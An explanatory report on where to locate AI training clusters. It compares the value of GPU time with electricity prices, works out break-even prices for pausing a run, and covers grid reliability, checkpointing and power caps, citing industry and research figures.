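# Where to locate AI training clusters: electricity cost, pausing, and the contrast with always-on services

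## Training and serving as electrical loads

An AI training cluster is a large collection of specialized chips, wired together in one or more buildings, that a company uses to produce an AI model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and researchers have measured Nvidia's H100 more than any other. The largest clusters draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. A company choosing a site has to consider what power costs there, how soon it can be delivered, how often it fails, and how much harm a failure does. That harm depends on whether the chips are training a model or serving one to users.

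A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Serving already uses more electricity than training. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that training accounted for about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024 and that its share will fall to roughly 20% by 2030. Companies often build a site for only one of the two jobs (*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, 2026), so training and serving can end up in different places.

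### A batch job and a live service

A model is a very large set of numbers, which are close to random when training starts. However many chips a training run uses, they all work on one job. The chips take in a batch of text, compute the model's predictions, measure the error and work out a small correction to every number. Then all the chips pool their corrections, apply them and go on to the next batch. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the scale with Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained this way on 16,000 H100s.

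Training a model is what computing people call a batch job, because nobody is waiting for the result of any single step. If the power fails on Tuesday night and the run resumes on Wednesday night from a saved copy of its state (a checkpoint), the model is finished about a day late but works just as well.

In serving, by contrast, the operator loads copies of the finished model onto many servers, and each copy answers its own stream of requests. A copy processes the user's prompt, then generates the reply piece by piece while the user watches. Mughees and colleagues conclude that an operator generally cannot defer or interrupt these requests without missing the response times that users expect. A server that is idle at 4 a.m. also cannot answer 11 a.m. requests in advance.

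*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, simulates a year at a 10-megawatt data center running training and fine-tuning jobs (fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a new task) and a year at a 1-megawatt data center serving a language model, each at several levels of use. With servers occupied 80% of the time on average, about three quarters of the jobs at the first site had to queue, and the average wait was 6.5 hours, but every job was completed. At the serving site, the same occupancy left about 15% of requests unanswered, because the simulation capped the request rate on each server to keep replies under ten seconds and counted the excess as lost.

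Operators of serving fleets buy enough chips to meet peak demand, which leaves the chips underused at other times. In the production traffic that *ROSE* (2026) examines, the request rate peaks at 1.7 times its 24-hour average, and the chips' computing units are active 18.9% of the time on average.

Some requests to a finished model can wait, such as when a company needs a million documents summarized by Friday. Engineers call this offline inference, and for siting purposes it behaves more like training than like live serving. From here on, "serving" means live serving unless otherwise noted.

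### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the grid connection

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount that a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. A site drawing a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. Utilities price energy by the megawatt-hour but size the wires by the megawatt, so two sites with the same yearly consumption can need very different connections.

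Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, put California's electricity demand on a typical day at 30 to 40 gigawatts (GW), or 30,000 to 40,000 megawatts (MW). Data centers built before the AI boom usually stayed under 100 MW, a few tenths of a percent of the state's demand. Training campuses start at around 300 MW, and plans go up to 10 GW. Bashir and colleagues count a few dozen training sites and hundreds of serving sites.

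Only part of a site's power reaches the computers. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total facility power}}{\text{power used by computing equipment}}$$

A PUE of 1 means no overhead. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* gives an average PUE of about 1.14 for sites with AI equipment, compared with 1.45 for all American data centers in 2024. At 1.14, a site drawing 100 MW delivers about 88 MW to its computers.

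Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses a much higher figure of 1.4, partly because it samples different buildings and partly because it calculates the ratio at maximum load. Maximum load matters for the size of a grid connection, while the Berkeley figure is the one to use for a year's electricity bill. Epoch AI also adds the processors, switches and storage that surround each GPU, and arrives at 2.44 watts of peak facility power for every watt of GPU power. The Colossus 1 data center provides a rough check. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes it as having over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. That is nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or about twice the 700-watt rating of a single H100.

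Before a large user can draw power from the grid, the utility has to approve the connection and someone has to build it. This process, called interconnection, often takes longer than building the data center. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) reports that a very large campus can be ready in about two years, while the substations and transmission lines it needs can take five to ten. The Berkeley paper estimates that sites use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, because they keep spare equipment and need room for maintenance, but it notes that there are hardly any good records of this.

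Availability is the share of hours in a year in which power, or a service, is on. Engineers count it in nines:

- 99% (two nines) allows about 88 hours off per year.
- 99.9% (three nines) allows just under 9 hours.
- 99.99% (four nines) allows about 53 minutes.
- 99.999% (five nines) allows about 5 minutes.

Each extra nine of availability usually means paying for batteries, generators or a second power line. This may be worthwhile for a live service, but it is much less clear that a training run needs the same protection.

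Power engineers use the word "curtailment" for both load reductions and surplus renewable power. A load reduction is a cut in a data center's power use at the grid operator's request, typically on a very hot or very cold day when supply is short. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a contract for such cuts has to set out the notice period, the recovery afterwards and the consequences of failing to deliver. Surplus renewable power is wind or solar output that would go to waste because the grid cannot carry it or has no use for it at that hour. A data center could help by using more power at those times, provided that it is on the same side of any congested lines as the wind or solar farm.

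### Load through the day

A training run draws nearly constant power from hour to hour. Mughees and colleagues compare it to a large industrial plant with steady demand, since the chips work at or near full power for several days to several months. Within each second, power use varies much more, because chips that pause together make the whole facility's power jump. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) attributes this pattern to training and not to serving. These swings average out over an hour.

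*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (Fatima and Li, 2026) uses a nearly flat 24-hour profile for training, with average power at 98.7% of peak power. This ratio is called the load factor. Fatima and Li generated the profile with a software tool, so the figure is closer to an informed assumption than to a measurement.

Servers doing real work rarely draw their rated power, which is the manufacturer's figure for the most they could draw. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-GPU H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 82% of its 10.2-kilowatt rating. In the training site simulated by Vercellino and colleagues, power never went much above 73% of the rating, even with every server busy. That figure may be low for a frontier run because it is based on jobs that used at most 16 servers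 and were not tuned to make full use of the hardware. A reasonable working range is 70 to 80% of rated power.

Idle time pulls the yearly average down a little. Smith and colleagues calculate average power as

$$P_{\text{avg}} = u\,P_{\text{operating}} + (1-u)\,P_{\text{idle}}$$

where $u$ is utilization, the average intensity of computing as a share of the maximum. They assume $u$ = 80% for training and about 20% for serving in 2030, and an idle server that still draws 20% of its rated power. If operating power is 80% of the rating, a training server then averages 68% of rated power and a serving server 32%. The serving figure is the shaky one. It rests on conversations with industry experts, some of whom also suspected that idle servers kept ready for quick replies draw as much as half their rated power.

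Serving demand rises and falls with the working day. In the data that Vercellino and colleagues used, requests climb after 9 a.m., drop after 10 p.m. and are lower at weekends. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) followed a production service whose total traffic grew, peaked and then shrank, but the daily and weekly pattern persisted throughout. Companies try to flatten this pattern. For two weeks in March 2026, Anthropic doubled many users' limits except from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern Time on weekdays, when the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon and people on both continents are at work (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026).

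Production data suggest that the electricity used for serving falls much less at night than the number of requests does. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) analyzes two weeks of traffic, with 11.69 million requests, and finds that on weekday nights requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level while GPU power stayed at 80%. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a general description with a much deeper dip, in which serving sites run at 90 to 100% of capacity in business hours and 45 to 50% between 1 and 5 a.m.

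A serving chip draws most of its power well before it is fully loaded. Vercellino and colleagues measured a four-GPU server answering a steady stream of prompts, and its power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 prompts per second. Under their limits for acceptable response times, the server could handle 50 prompts per second for conversation and 100 for coding. It therefore drew nearly its maximum power at half its permitted load for conversation and a quarter for coding. Operators could save more electricity by moving all work off some servers at night and switching them off, but they have other uses for them. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reproduces a statement in which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that serving occupied 278 of its eight-GPU servers at the peak of one day and 226.75 on average. At night the company used the freed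 servers for research and training.

Li's study gives the best view of a whole fleet that does both training and serving. It covers 185 days of records from 155,410 GPUs belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. The records contain no power readings, so Li reconstructed the power from the chips' activity. Within a typical day, the load varied by just about 6% of its average. The load factor over the whole period was only 0.82, but the fleet's power use grew by 39% between the first and last weeks, which by itself lowers the load factor. Idle chips with no assigned job accounted for 1.6% of the power, so Alibaba had almost no spare GPUs.

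Hour by hour, a training run and a large serving fleet have more similar power demand than their purposes would suggest. The main difference is that an outage only delays a training run, but it immediately cuts off a serving fleet's users unless another site can take over their requests.

That makes training seem well suited to electricity with an intermittent supply. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Chien argued that flexible data centers could help match demand to the variable output of renewables. He said the obstacle is that data centers are expensive investments that their owners have already optimized for cost. Together, these two points make it hard to decide where to put a training cluster.

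Work that can wait, such as AI training, seems suited to cheap, remote or intermittent power. A training run doesn't need to be near users, and it can pause when wind power drops.

GPUs cost so much that their owners want them running all the time. Pausing them to wait for cheaper electricity loses more than it saves, because an hour of computing time is worth far more than the power it uses.

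## The cost of idle chips compared with the cost of electricity

An example cluster has 100,000 H100s and draws 100 MW on average. Each GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour) is worth $2.40, so one hour of the cluster's computing is worth $240,000, while the electricity for that hour costs $5,000 at $50/MWh. Later dollar comparisons use this cluster unless otherwise noted.

Both inputs are close to what operators see. An eight-GPU H100 server averaging 68% of its 10.2-kilowatt rating draws about 870 watts per chip, or roughly a kilowatt at a PUE of 1.14. The $2.40 is a rental price. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, reports in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* that the middle half of H100 contract prices ran from $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026.

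### The break-even electricity price

Suppose the owner pauses a training run for an hour. The run finishes an hour later, and whatever the chips were going to do next also starts an hour later, so the owner loses one hour of computing and avoids buying some electricity. Let $V$ be the value of a GPU-hour, $e$ the energy in megawatt-hours that one chip and its share of the building use in an hour, and $f$ the fraction of that power that the machines keep drawing while idle. The pause saves money only if the electricity price is above

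$$p^* = \frac{V}{(1-f)\,e}$$

This is the break-even electricity price. If the machines go completely dark, $f$ is zero and the break-even is $2.40 / 0.001, or $2,400/MWh.

Paused servers usually stay on, though. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (Zhou and Cavraro, 2026) assumes that a GPU and its share of the server draw 320 watts when idle, and its other parameters imply about 1,045 watts during training. Because the idle machine still draws about 30% of its training power, pausing saves less electricity, and the break-even price rises to about $3,400/MWh.

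Wholesale prices are nearly always far lower. Zhou and Cavraro use prices from California's day-ahead market, where buyers commit to purchases for each hour of the following day. At three data-center locations in 2025, these prices averaged $39/MWh and peaked at $199. In the most expensive hour of the year, the example cluster's electricity would have cost $19,900, about a twelfth of what its computing was worth. On 102 days the price fell below zero at at least one location, so buyers there were paid to use power. A training run can't use much more power in those hours because it is already running at or near full power.

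Price caps limit how much a pause can save. Federal rules stop generators in most American wholesale markets from offering power above $2,000/MWh, although grid operators can add shortage charges that take the final price higher. Texas sets its own cap, which was $9,000/MWh during the winter storm of February 2021, and the price stayed there for about four days. Each hour of pausing would have saved the example cluster $630,000 in electricity, with idle machines still drawing 30% of their normal power, and cost it $240,000 in computing. The gain over four days would have been about $37 million. Texas lowered its cap to $5,000/MWh the following year, which cuts the gain to $110,000 an hour.

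An operator pays for these spikes only if it buys power at the wholesale price. *The Good Citizen Paradox* (Royal, 2026) describes data centers negotiating long-term contracts at a fixed price of around $50/MWh. Under such a contract, pausing during a spike saves no more than pausing at any other time, unless the operator can sell the unused power back.

### What cheap electricity is worth when choosing a site

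A permanently lower price is a different matter from an occasional spike, because it applies to all 8,760 hours of the year. Moving the example cluster from a site at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour ($40/MWh) to one at 8 cents adds

$$876{,}000\ \text{MWh} \times \$40/\text{MWh} \approx \$35\ \text{million per year}$$

The cluster produces $5.76 million of computing a day, so the yearly saving on electricity at the cheaper site equals about six days of lost operation. If that site loses two weeks a year to outages, it is the worse choice.

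At $50/MWh, the cluster's electricity costs $44 million a year, as much as 7.6 days of computing. An owner would therefore do better to pay $50/MWh for a steady supply than to take free power that is available less than about 98% of the time.

The same method gives the value of higher availability, not counting the work that a run loses each time it stops. Going from 99% to 99.9% recovers 79 hours of computing a year, worth $19 million. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $1.9 million a year, and going from there to 99.999% is worth about $190,000. An owner could therefore justify spending millions a year to get from 99% to 99.9%, but very little to get from 99.99% to 99.999%.

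Electricity is a larger share of the cost of owning a cluster than of its rental value, because rent also has to cover the landlord's profit. Epoch AI models a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's GB200 systems, a generation newer than the H100. Owning and running it costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of equipment. The model has electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and 71% utilization, so the yearly power bill per megawatt is

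$$1.14 \times 0.71 \times 8{,}760\ \text{MWh} \times \$83.40/\text{MWh} \approx \$590{,}000$$

That is about 7% of the total, though the share depends heavily on how long the chips last. If the owner replaces the computing equipment after three years, Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 million per megawatt and electricity's share falls to 4.5%. If the equipment lasts seven years, the total falls to $7 million and the share rises to 8.4%. In the same model, doubling the electricity price from 4 to 8 cents would raise the cost of ownership by about 3.5%.

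If everything else is equal, an owner will still take the cheaper site, since at a gigawatt the 4-cent difference comes to $350 million a year. But sites are rarely equal in other respects, and when power arrives can easily matter more. The consulting firm Charles River Associates calculates in *EFLOPS >> MWs* (2025) that a large cloud company would pay almost 25% more for energy to start a year sooner.

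### A simulated year in California

Zhou and Cavraro of the National Laboratory of the Rockies tested how much a large fleet could save by following electricity prices. They simulated 210,000 GPUs, with 90,000 in Silicon Valley and 60,000 each in Los Angeles and San Diego, for every day of 2025. Training runs occupied 26% of the chips, and each run had to stay at its own site. The rest of the work was live serving and short jobs, such as fine-tuning, that were due 6 to 24 hours after they arrived. Each day an optimizer chose which chips ran which work, at which hour and at what power level.

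To find out where the savings came from, they compared four schedules for the fleet that all finish the same work. In the baseline, every job starts on arrival and runs at full power. The second schedule optimizes chip use but ignores hourly prices, the third responds to prices at each site, and the fourth can also move work between sites.

| Source of saving | Share of the baseline energy bill |
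|---|---|
| Running chips more efficiently | 3.8% |
| Moving work to cheaper hours | 2.3% |
| Moving work between sites | 0.2% |
| Total | 6.3% |

The total saving is $4.1 million a year, about 0.1% of the value of the fleet's computing capacity. That capacity is worth $3.7 billion a year at $2 per GPU-hour, the value that Zhou and Cavraro assume.

More than half of the saving came from spreading serving and short jobs over spare chips and running each chip at lower power, where it does more work per unit of energy. This part of the saving didn't depend on electricity prices. For training, the optimizer gained less than 1% this way, because the runs were already using every chip they could and lower power would only have slowed them. Only about 75% of the fleet's chips were in use on average, and a fleet with almost no spare GPUs, like Alibaba's, would have much less room to save this way.

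Changing when work ran saved money mainly by moving it to midday, when solar output pushes prices down. The saving reached about 7% in March and April but only about 1% from July to September. Moving work between sites helped on a few days when local prices diverged. On April 7, for instance, midday prices were negative in the two southern cities and averaged $25/MWh in Silicon Valley. The optimizer moved about 6 MW of load away from there, which cut that day's bill by 2.1%. Zhou and Cavraro expect larger gains between regions whose prices differ more.

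The optimizer never deferred training, which Zhou and Cavraro attribute to their assumption of $2 per GPU-hour. The electricity for an hour of training on one chip cost about 3 cents at the average price. With their figures for power, a delay would have saved money only if the price in a given hour was about $2,500/MWh above the day's average. The highest price all year was $199/MWh.

So the simulation does not provide independent evidence that training should run through expensive hours. It applies the break-even calculation to a realistic fleet, and its result is only as reliable as the assumed $2 cost of delaying a GPU-hour. The simulation itself gives some reason to use a lower figure. Zhou and Cavraro justify the $2 by arguing that work put off today displaces other work later, but a quarter of their chips were idle on average, and the training runs had 15% of slack before their deadlines.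 If delaying a GPU-hour had cost the owner 10 cents, an electricity price about $125 above the day's average would have justified a delay, leaving aside the cost of restarting.

### The calculation with other rents and other chips

The rental price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October 2026, the price in actual deals was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

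The newest chips rent for much more but also use more power. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rental prices on November 28 of $9.52 per GPU-hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300. Nvidia rates these chips at about 1,000 and 1,400 watts. Epoch AI's rounded multiplier of 2.5, which accounts for the rest of the facility, raises these figures to 2.5 and 3.5 kilowatts.

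For old chips, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has the cheapest listings from more than 35 cloud providers. The A100 (2020) starts at 13 cents an hour and the V100 (2017) at about 5 cents. The table also applies Epoch AI's multiplier to these chips and assumes that a pause switches the machines off completely.

| Chip and type of price | Value of a GPU-hour | Power per chip | Break-even price |
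|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 1 kW | $1,700/MWh |
| H100, example cluster | $2.40 | 1 kW | $2,400/MWh |
| H100, actual deals, October 2026 | $2.74 | 1 kW | $2,740/MWh |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | 1 kW | $3,530/MWh |
| B200, November 2026 | $9.52 | 2.5 kW | $3,800/MWh |
| B300, November 2026 | $10.85 | 3.5 kW | $3,100/MWh |
| A100, cheapest listing | $0.13 | 1 kW | $130/MWh |
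| V100, cheapest listing | $0.05 | 0.75 kW | $70/MWh |

The conclusion is the same for the H100 and newer chips. The 2.5 multiplier is for peak power, so the break-even for the B200 and B300 is probably higher than the figure in the table.

Pausing can save money on the oldest chips, since a break-even of $70 or $130/MWh is within the range of ordinary California prices. However, the cheapest listing is a poor guide to the market. GPUTable's cheapest H100 costs about 16 cents an hour, a small fraction of what buyers were paying in October, and its listings include spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice. CoreWeave said in its *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that its average A100 price had risen during 2025 and that customers wanted older chips largely for inference. An A100 that rents for 50 cents an hour still has a break-even of about $500/MWh. The exception therefore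 applies to chips near the end of their working lives, which nobody would choose for a frontier run.

Rents may be about to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in late 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX is cutting the rent on its Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) from $15.50 to about $11. But EconoTimes recorded weekly rent increases for the H100 and B200 at the end of November. If competition eventually drove rents down to the cost of ownership, Epoch AI's model would put the floor at roughly $8.5 million per megawatt, or about $1,200 for each megawatt-hour the data center uses. That is still six times the highest California electricity price of 2025.

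### Whether rent measures what an hour is worth

The owner of a frontier run may value an hour of cluster time at more or less than the market rent, though renting out the chips is a real alternative. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* draws on conversations with brokers who arrange such deals. But nobody rents 100,000 chips just for the hour of a price spike. The owner who pauses for that hour loses an hour at the end of the run, when the cluster would otherwise have been free for the next job or tenant.

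The value of an hour of computing time depends on how the owner would sell it. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly revenue per megawatt of computing equipment in contracts of different lengths. A five-year deal between Microsoft and the cloud company Iren pays $9.7 million, recent three-year deals pay over $20 million, and CoreWeave's contracts for three to six months pay about $40 million. Spread over every hour of the year, these revenues range from $1,100 to nearly $4,600 per megawatt-hour. Part of the gap comes from differences in chips, signing dates and the buyers' creditworthiness. Even so, an owner who expects to sell spare time on short contracts should value an hour much more highly than one with a five-year contract.

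A developer racing its competitors could lose more than the rental value of its idle chips. Suppose a new model will earn $4 billion in profit during the year before a successor replaces it. An hour's delay could then cost up to $460,000, nearly twice the example cluster's hourly rental value. The loss would be smaller if the delay also pushed back the successor, because the profit would then arrive later instead of disappearing.

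Royal's estimates are far higher. They convert the revenue from AI computing into the highest electricity price that each kind of work could support, from about $250/MWh for the cheapest inference to $49,000–$74,000/MWh or more for frontier training and premium inference. At $49,000/MWh, the example cluster would have to bring in $43 billion a year, about 20 times the rental value of its computing. Royal presents the estimates as a limit on what data centers can afford, not a prediction of how they will behave. They are little help in estimating the cost of a short pause, which delays a model's revenue but doesn't eliminate it.

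An idle hour may also cost the developer less than the chips' rent. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the prices companies charge for AI output fell sharply. A developer could therefore be paying more for an hour of computing than it will ever earn. An hour is also worth little if the developer has spare chips, or if the run will finish before the team is ready to test the model.

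With idle machines drawing 30% of their power, the highest California electricity price of 2025 would justify a pause only if an H100-hour were worth less than 14 cents, which is 94% below the example cluster's $2.40. Recent contract and transaction prices for the H100 are all far above 14 cents, so ordinary differences in electricity price would matter only for a training run that could be delayed at almost no cost to the owner.

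### Why bitcoin miners switch off

Bitcoin miners also fill large buildings with specialized chips, and they do switch off when power is expensive. Riot Platforms, a mining company with large sites in Texas, reported $31.7 million in power credits for August 2023, a month of extreme heat. Most of this came from selling back electricity that it had bought on long-term contracts. The 333 bitcoin it mined that month were worth only about $9 million.

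The difference is due to the cost of the machines. Iren, a former bitcoin miner, is buying $5.8 billion of servers for its 200 MW contract with Microsoft, or $29 million per megawatt. Mining machines cost on the order of $1 million per megawatt. Over five years of continuous use, the AI servers cost about $660 per megawatt-hour of electricity used, and the mining machines about $23.

Money already spent on machines is gone whether they run or not, so it affects the decision to pause only through revenue. The bitcoin network issues new coins at a fixed rate, and miners share them roughly in proportion to their computing power. When mining is very profitable, more companies buy machines and everyone's share shrinks, until revenue barely covers electricity and the cheap hardware. A miner paying $50/MWh for power needs only about $73/MWh in revenue to cover both. If it earns that much and the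 wholesale price rises to $100/MWh, it should stop mining and, if its contract allows, sell the power.

Nobody would build an AI cluster for revenue of $73/MWh, because its revenue has to cover hundreds of dollars of hardware costs per megawatt-hour. The owner therefore loses a lot by stopping, even when power is expensive. Older heavy industries behave more like miners. According to Royal, aluminum smelters shut down production lines when power reaches $60 to $80/MWh, and electric steel furnaces cut back at $100 to $160/MWh. A grid operator used to customers like these cannot count on high prices alone to make a training cluster reduce its load.

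## How a training run is paused or slowed, and what is lost

High electricity prices rarely justify stopping a training run, but the run may have to stop anyway if the grid operator asks for a load reduction or the power fails. The owner then loses the idle hours and the time it takes to restart. A run that stops without warning also has to repeat some of its work.

### A planned pause

With a few minutes' notice, a planned pause goes like this:

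1. The chips finish the step they are on and save a checkpoint. It holds the model's numbers, the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm uses to size its corrections) and the run's place in the training data. For a large model this can come to terabytes.
2. The training program stops.
3. The chips lower their power gradually, so that the generators on the grid can follow.
4. When the pause is over, the operator starts the program again on every server, and the chips reconnect to one another.
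5. Each chip loads its part of the checkpoint.
6. Training resumes with the next batch of data.

Saving progress before ending a job was not always routine. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that added a feature for this only after restarts had wiped out a lot of work on an earlier model.

Most of the extra time goes into restarting. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that connecting the chips during restarts at Meta took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step could then take several minutes, instead of the usual 20 seconds or so, because the program has to compile code and line up data. The whole restart took up to 10 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

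A training job resumes faster if it keeps the same servers with their software still loaded. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of resuming a job on 16,384 GPUs after a change to its code. Reusing the existing setup took 65 seconds, while handing back all the machines and queuing the job again took 768 seconds.

A four-hour pause costs the example cluster $960,000 of computing. If restarting takes 15 minutes, somewhat longer than at Meta, that adds $60,000. With idle machines drawing 30% of their normal power, the pause avoids 280 MWh of electricity use, so it saves money only if the price is above about $3,640/MWh. The restart matters more in a shorter pause, and for a one-hour pause the break-even price rises to nearly $4,300/MWh.

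### An unplanned pause

When the power fails without warning, the run also loses everything it has computed since the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues save a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. An outage can come at any point between checkpoints, so the average loss is 17 minutes of work, worth $67,000 on the example cluster. An unplanned four-hour outage costs about $1.09 million, only 7% more than a planned pause of the same length.

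Frequent short outages are much worse than a single long one of the same total length. If a site without backup power loses its supply for four hours a year in sixteen 15-minute blackouts, the cost is about $3 million, because each blackout adds 17 minutes of repeated work and 15 minutes of restarting. A single four-hour outage would add these delays only once, though the site's availability would be the same. Anyone choosing a site therefore needs to know how often the power fails as well as how many hours a year it is out.

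Batteries can prevent much of this loss. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) puts the usual battery backup in a data center at about five minutes. That covers the briefest interruptions, and in a longer one it should leave time to save a checkpoint before the batteries run out.

### How often to save

Saving often means less work to repeat after a failure, but each save may hold up training for a while. Let $\delta$ be the length of that delay, $T$ the time between saves and $M$ the mean time between failures. Saving then takes up a share $\delta/T$ of the run. Each failure destroys $T/2$ of work on average, and there is one failure in every period $M$, so repeated work takes up a share $T/(2M)$. The total loss is

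$$L(T) = \frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

This is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{\delta}{T^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^* = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

Under the Young/Daly rule, the best interval between checkpoints is the square root of (2 × the time to save a checkpoint × the mean time between failures). Restart time doesn't affect the interval, because a restart takes equally long however recent the checkpoint is. Planned pauses don't count as failures, since the run saves just before them.

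*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned. The other 419 were unplanned and came every 3.1 hours on average. Meta traced about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Three were due to power supplies inside the servers, and loss of grid power at the site is not among the listed causes.

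The table applies the rule to that failure rate, using saving times that Wan and colleagues measured on 16,384 GPUs with a different model.

| Way of saving | Delay per save | Best interval | Time lost to saves and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, training waits | 13 s | 9 minutes | 4.8% |
| Copy to server memory | 0.18 s | 63 seconds | 0.6% |
| ByteDance's system | 0.02 s | 21 seconds | 0.2% |

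ByteDance's system is so fast because it copies the data over connections that training isn't using at that moment, while the chips keep computing. Wan and colleagues could save after every step and lose less than 0.9% of the training speed. *GoCkpt* (2025) also concludes that the time spent on each save and reload matters more than the interval between saves. At the best interval the loss is $\sqrt{2\delta/M}$, so making saves 100 times faster cuts the loss by a factor of ten.

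A copy in server memory protects well against one broken chip, but not against a blackout, which erases the memory of every server at the site. For a run on an unreliable power supply, the interval that matters is the one between saves to permanent storage. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule and reports an interval of 48 minutes for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model.

Missing the ideal interval between saves does little harm. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 GPUs that failed about every 56 hours. For part of the run, it saved every 2.2 hours, three times the ideal interval. By the formula, this raised the share of time lost from about 1.3% to 2.2%. Each failure lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, close to half the interval, as the formula assumes. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) also finds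 that lost time rises only gradually as the interval grows past the ideal.

### What interruptions cost in practice

Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, is the usual measure of how well a run copes with interruptions. Llama 3 achieved more than 90% over 54 days, so it lost at most 130 hours, or about 17 minutes per interruption, including the time spent saving. The run stopped between eight and nine times a day, but staff had to do significant manual work only three times. One load reduction a month would add little to the lost time.

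Later systems do better at similar sizes. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97% on about 32,000.

Much larger runs are harder to keep going because there are more parts to fail and each restart takes longer. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If restarting takes 10 of those minutes, only 44% of the time is left for training. Their expected failure rate may be too high. Their 32,000-GPU run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would be interrupted every 50 minutes.

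One solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The returning group copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a correction of zero to the step it missed. This shortened the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The amount of data per step varies as a result, but in tests on 256 GPUs this made no significant difference to the finished model.

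Meta keeps each group inside one building or part of a building, so the method might also help when a single building loses power. It doesn't help when the whole site loses power, because every group stops at once and the run has to reload from permanent storage.

### Slowing the run with a power cap

The operator can also reduce power use without stopping the run by setting a power cap, which is a limit on a chip's power draw. The chip stays within the limit by running at a lower clock speed. Because the run continues, it doesn't have to reload or repeat anything. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's servers apply a new limit in less than a second.

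In synchronous training, all chips exchange results at every step, so a few heavily capped chips would hold up the rest. The cap should therefore be the same on every chip, and Ardestani and colleagues accordingly spread a cut as evenly as they can across a job's chips.

Slightly lowering the limit on a chip's power slows it only a little. Before Meta built its 150 MW data center for 83,000 GB200 chips, it simulated how they would perform at different power limits. In the simulation, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced power by 17% and speed by 5%. Lowering it to 900 watts reduced power by 25% and speed by 12%. Meta chose to run the chips permanently at 960 watts, later raised to 1,020, because it could then fit more of them into the same 150 MW.

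A cluster operator that has already capped its chips' power has less left to cut when the grid operator asks for a load reduction. Lowering a chip from 1,000 to 900 watts saves 10% of its power and slows it by about 7%. Further cuts lose more speed for each watt saved.

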